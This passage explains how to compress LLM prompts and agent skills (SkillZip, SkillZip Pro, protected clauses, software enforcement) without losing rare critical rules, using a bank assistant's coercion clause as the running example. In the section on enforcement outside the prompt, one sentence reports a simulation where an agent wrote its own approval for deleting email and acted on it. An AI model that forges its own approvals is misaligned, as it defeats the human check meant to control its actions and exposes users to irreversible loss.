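A hard constraint prevents the search from even considering certain deletions. Let *R* be the set of protected clauses. A search that balances the score *S*(*T*) against a reward *r* for each token saved then becomes

$$\max_{T}\; S(T) - r\sum_{i \in T} L_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \subseteq T$$

If E is in *R*, pruning cannot delete it, whatever the score or length reward. Giving coercion failures a higher weight is less reliable, because a large enough length reward could still outweigh them. The weight would also have no effect if the scoring set contained no coerced customers.

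This constraint preserves exact sentences, so the program can't merge two copies of a protected rule. SkillZip, which Bai and colleagues published in August 2026, instead requires the finished text to contain every requirement, in whatever wording. It uses no scoring set. It begins by converting a skill into a "typed contract" with six parts:

| Part | Contents | Possible example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
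| Interface | The skill's purpose and when to use it | Questions about cards |
| Workflow | Steps, branches and stopping conditions | Stop and hand over (E) |
| Tool protocol | Tools, their required inputs and error handling | The handover tool, if there is one |
| Scoped rules | What the agent must, must not or should preferably do, and where | A, C and D |
| Output contract | Format and required fields | B |
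| Supporting evidence | Examples, templates and reasons | None |

SkillZip uses a language model to extract the requirements and record the condition, strength and source passage of each. A program rejects any record that cites no source or turns a rule into its opposite. If the model's confidence about a passage is low, SkillZip copies the passage word for word and locks it. Later updates can't delete a locked passage unless the user approves.

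SkillZip then looks for the shortest text that still covers everything it extracted:

$$\min_{K,\,U}\; L(K) + L(U \mid K) \quad \text{subject to } K \text{ and } U \text{ covering every extracted requirement}$$

Here *K* contains shared rules and procedures, *U* contains text that is unique, exceptional or uncertain, and *L* is length in tokens.

The definition of "covering" rules out some merges. If every branch of a skill contains the same ban, SkillZip can state it once above them, but a ban that appears in only one branch has to stay in that branch. A general rule doesn't cover its exceptions. SkillZip can delete an example that only illustrates a stated format, but if the example is the only place where a required field appears, SkillZip first has to state that field as a rule. This addresses the recurring fault in the skills SkillReducer damaged, where an example had also served as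 the specification.

The trigger rate *p* doesn't appear in this problem, so a unique requirement survives however rarely a task needs it. Bai and colleagues state this as a corollary, which they call rare-rule preservation. Their proof is that any text without the only statement of a requirement breaks the constraint.

The corollary holds only if SkillZip extracted the requirement or locked the passage as uncertain. If the model confidently misclassifies a rule as background, nothing protects that rule. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say SkillZip should err towards keeping too much text.

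### SkillZip's results

Bai and colleagues tested SkillZip on skills that an optimizer had expanded through repeated revision. They used three models on three benchmarks, covering web search, research-level mathematics and spreadsheets:

| | Average reduction in length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed skill | 0% | 0.570 |
| SkillReducer | 9.2% | 0.544 |
| SkillZip | 31.2% | 0.577 |

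SkillZip scored higher than the uncompressed skill in five of the nine model-benchmark combinations and lower in the other four. The results have no margins of error, so the average gain of 0.007 is best read as no visible change. SkillZip took an average of 286 seconds per skill, compared with 1,000 for SkillReducer. It made four to eight calls to the compressing model and ran no tasks, while SkillReducer made three calls and ran 40 to 80 tasks.

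These benchmarks measure ordinary task performance. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test rare rules, and Bai and colleagues don't report how many requirements the extractor misses. The experiments therefore show that SkillZip can remove repetition without obvious harm, but the claim about rare rules depends on the proof and its condition.

The appendix prints one mathematics skill before and after compression, which cut it from 936 tokens to 638. Most of the saving comes from merging repeated rules and dropping small words. One rule originally ended with an instruction to reject invalid candidates and "not list them in the final" answer box. The shortened version ends "do not list final" followed by the command for the box, which read literally is an instruction to leave out the answer. The other instructions make the intended meaning fairly clear, but the example shows how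 a requirement can count as covered even when compression has garbled its wording.

### SkillZip Pro and the moderation skill

SkillZip Pro extends SkillZip to skills with several files. Bai and colleagues compare it with a "flat" method that joins the files, runs SkillZip on the result and splits it up again. One skill had fifteen strategy files for mathematics problems, with many rules repeated between them. The flat method kept two of the files. SkillZip Pro moved the repeated rules into shared files and kept all fifteen, cutting one of them from 527 tokens to 160.

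The flat method used SkillZip's own compressor, so its failure is a reason for caution about the guarantee. In these experiments a fixed program, not a language model, extracted the requirements. Bai and colleagues don't identify which step failed, but the constraint evidently didn't preserve the skill.

Their content-moderation service gives a better idea of what protection costs. The extractor had missed most of the skill's obligations, which left compression free to remove many exemptions. Bai and colleagues then locked the exemptions, protected the other obligations, and required evidence for every deletion:

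| Version | Text removed | Accuracy | Accuracy of the original in the same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, two compressors | 71.4% and 75.8% | 70% and 62% | 88% |
| Protected, with deletion only if a copy or merged rule remains | 13.8% | 89% | 88% |
| Also allowing deletion if a model judges a passage redundant | 32.7% | 88% | 88% |
| Also applying that judgment to the main file | 38.1% | 89% in both runs | 92% and 91% |

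Before clauses were protected, a passage could be deleted if the program didn't recognise it as required. Under protection, every deletion needed a recorded reason, and the model's judgment was not an acceptable reason for deleting an exemption, a prohibition or an output requirement.

Bai and colleagues describe the final version as having no quality loss. It got 178 of 200 decisions right, compared with 183 for the original. The difference could be noise, but a real loss of a few points is also possible. As before, the test measured accuracy on ordinary moderation cases, not on each exemption.

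### Enforcement outside the prompt

All these protections keep clauses in the prompt, but a model can still fail to follow them. Software outside the prompt can enforce some requirements whatever the prompt contains.

A schema validator is a program that checks whether a reply has the required structure. It would catch every reply that breaks B, the JSON rule, and the bank could then ask the model to try again. But the bank would still need B. Removing it saves 20 tokens, leaving a 77-token prompt, but makes another 60% of replies fail. Sending the prompt again for those replies would add about 46 tokens per question on average. B becomes unnecessary only if the bank can restrict the model to valid JSON while it writes, an option some providers offer.

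Code can also handle most of D. Card numbers end in a check digit, so a program can recognise most of them and mask them before the model reads the message. It would miss a number that a customer spelled out in words or split across two messages.

For an agent that takes actions, the bank can build an approval step into the tool. If Summer Yue's email tool had held each batch of deletions until she pressed a button, she would not have lost any mail, even with her instruction missing from the summary. The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't write to. In the simulation of her case, one agent wrote its own approval and acted on it.

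E is harder to enforce because no simple pattern identifies a coerced customer. The bank's payment system could hold unusual transfers for review, which would limit the damage from a missed case. The assistant would still need E to recognise a customer who describes the threat but hasn't yet tried to pay.

Once software enforces a rule, the rule may be safe to delete from the prompt. SkillZip Pro allows the deletion if the rule exactly matches an entry in a list of guarantees, and it ties each entry to a specific version of the software. After the software changes, someone has to check the guarantees again or stop relying on them.

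With this step, the test skills shrank by an average of 21.1% instead of 15.3%. The guarantees in those experiments were instructions that the benchmark software gave the agent with every task, so the deleted rules still existed as text elsewhere. The result therefore isn't evidence that code can replace those rules.

### Objections to protecting clauses

If the bank protects every clause, its prompt will stay long. E alone takes up 40 of the 97 tokens, so locking it means pruning can remove at most 59% of the prompt. In longer prompts, merging repeated rules recovers some of the space. Bai and colleagues ran SkillZip after every revision of a mathematics skill. After sixteen rounds, the skill was 1.6 to 1.9 times its original length, compared with 2.5 to 3.7 times without SkillZip. With protection, the moderation skill shrank by 38% instead of 71%, but much of the larger reduction had come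 from deleting rules the skill needed.

Whoever chooses which clauses to protect can also miss a rare one, just as a scoring set can. Automatic extractors can too, as the moderation skill showed, including those that save constraints from context compaction. Keeping clauses by default and requiring a reason to delete them partly addresses this, because mistakes then tend to waste tokens instead of causing failures. For critical obligations, Bai and colleagues recommend human review or a formal specification. At the bank, the reviewer for E should come from the fraud team.

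A clause can also stay in the prompt but stop working. Han and Kim found requirements whose wording remained while the model's behavior changed. At the bank, a new line telling the assistant to resolve every request without transferring it to staff would conflict with E. Moving E under a heading about lost cards might make it seem to apply only to lost cards.

In SkillZip Pro's experiments, a method that compressed only the main file left the other files on disk but removed the instructions for choosing between them. A locked clause in one of those files would be intact but of little use. Protection therefore has to cover the passages that lead the model to a clause, and the bank has to test the whole finished prompt.

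Locking can also keep a clause the bank no longer needs. Newer models made some of Claude Code's instructions unnecessary, and a permanent lock would have kept them. Each lock should have an owner and a review date, and the bank should repeat the clause's tests when it changes models. If the assistant passes without the clause, the owner can release the lock. For E, the owner should require far more than 30 successful conversations.

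### A deletion procedure for the bank's prompt

For the five clauses, the bank could decide as follows:

| Clause | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A (policy text) | Leave it open to pruning | Every question tests it, and deleting it costs 15 points, so the score protects it |
| B (JSON) | Move it to code, then delete it | Code can enforce the format completely |
| C (yen) | Test it, and delete it only if the tests still pass | It is easy to test, and a mistake is no worse than other wrong answers |
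| D (card number) | Move most of the work to code and protect the clause as a backup | The mask will miss some numbers |
| E (coercion) | Protect it and test it | Failures are rare and costly, and code can't reliably detect them |

D is cheap and still prevents some leaks once the mask is in place. Suppose the mask catches 99% of card numbers. It then misses 50 of the 5,000 that customers type per million calls, and the assistant repeats about 20 more of those 50 without D than with it. At the LinkedIn prices used earlier, D costs about $60 per million calls, or $3 for each number it keeps out of a reply.

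Clause C will probably stay for now, since about 15 of its 30 tests should fail without it. A later model may format yen correctly without the clause, and the bank can then delete it.

The order of the work matters because deleting B before the software can enforce JSON would break the display:

1. Record each clause's reason, owner, tests and review date in a file beside the prompt.
2. Put the JSON restriction and the card-number mask into live use and confirm that they work.
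3. Lock D and E, then prune the rest, comparing every candidate with the original prompt.
4. Run every clause's tests on the finished prompt, including tests the search has never used.
5. Have an engineer and someone from the fraud team read the deletions and the whole finished prompt.
6. Give the new prompt to 1% of customers, keep the others on the old one, and expand in stages.
7. Restore the old prompt if failures appear.

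If C stays, the result has 77 tokens, compared with 22 for the version ddmin produced. The extra 55 tokens cost about $230 per million calls.

The staged release in step 6 checks for failures that the tests missed, but the bank has to know what to count. If the first 10,000 customers are typical, 200 will ask about yen and 10 will be under coercion. Complaints may quickly reveal a problem with yen, but handovers to the fraud team are a better signal for E. Assuming no ordinary customers reach the team by mistake, the bank should see about 10 handovers if E works and about two if something in the new prompt has cancelled its effect. If E works, a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time.

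Mistaken handovers weaken the signal. If the assistant also sends one ordinary customer in 1,000 to the team, the expected count falls from 20 to 12, and chance alone would produce 12 or fewer about 4% of the time. The bank should then wait for more data before expanding the release, and have the fraud team read some conversations that didn't lead to a handover.

When failures appear, the bank should restore the whole old prompt before looking for the cause, so that customers don't have to wait for an investigation. SkillZip Pro supports this by leaving the source files unchanged and backing up any earlier compressed version before replacing it. An engineer can then restore deleted clauses to the short prompt one at a time, in their original wording, and rerun the failed conversations several times. If restoring one clause fixes them, the bank should lock that clause and add the conversations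 to its tests. If no single clause fixes them, the engineer should try restoring clauses together and check whether the new wording conflicts with a clause that was never deleted.
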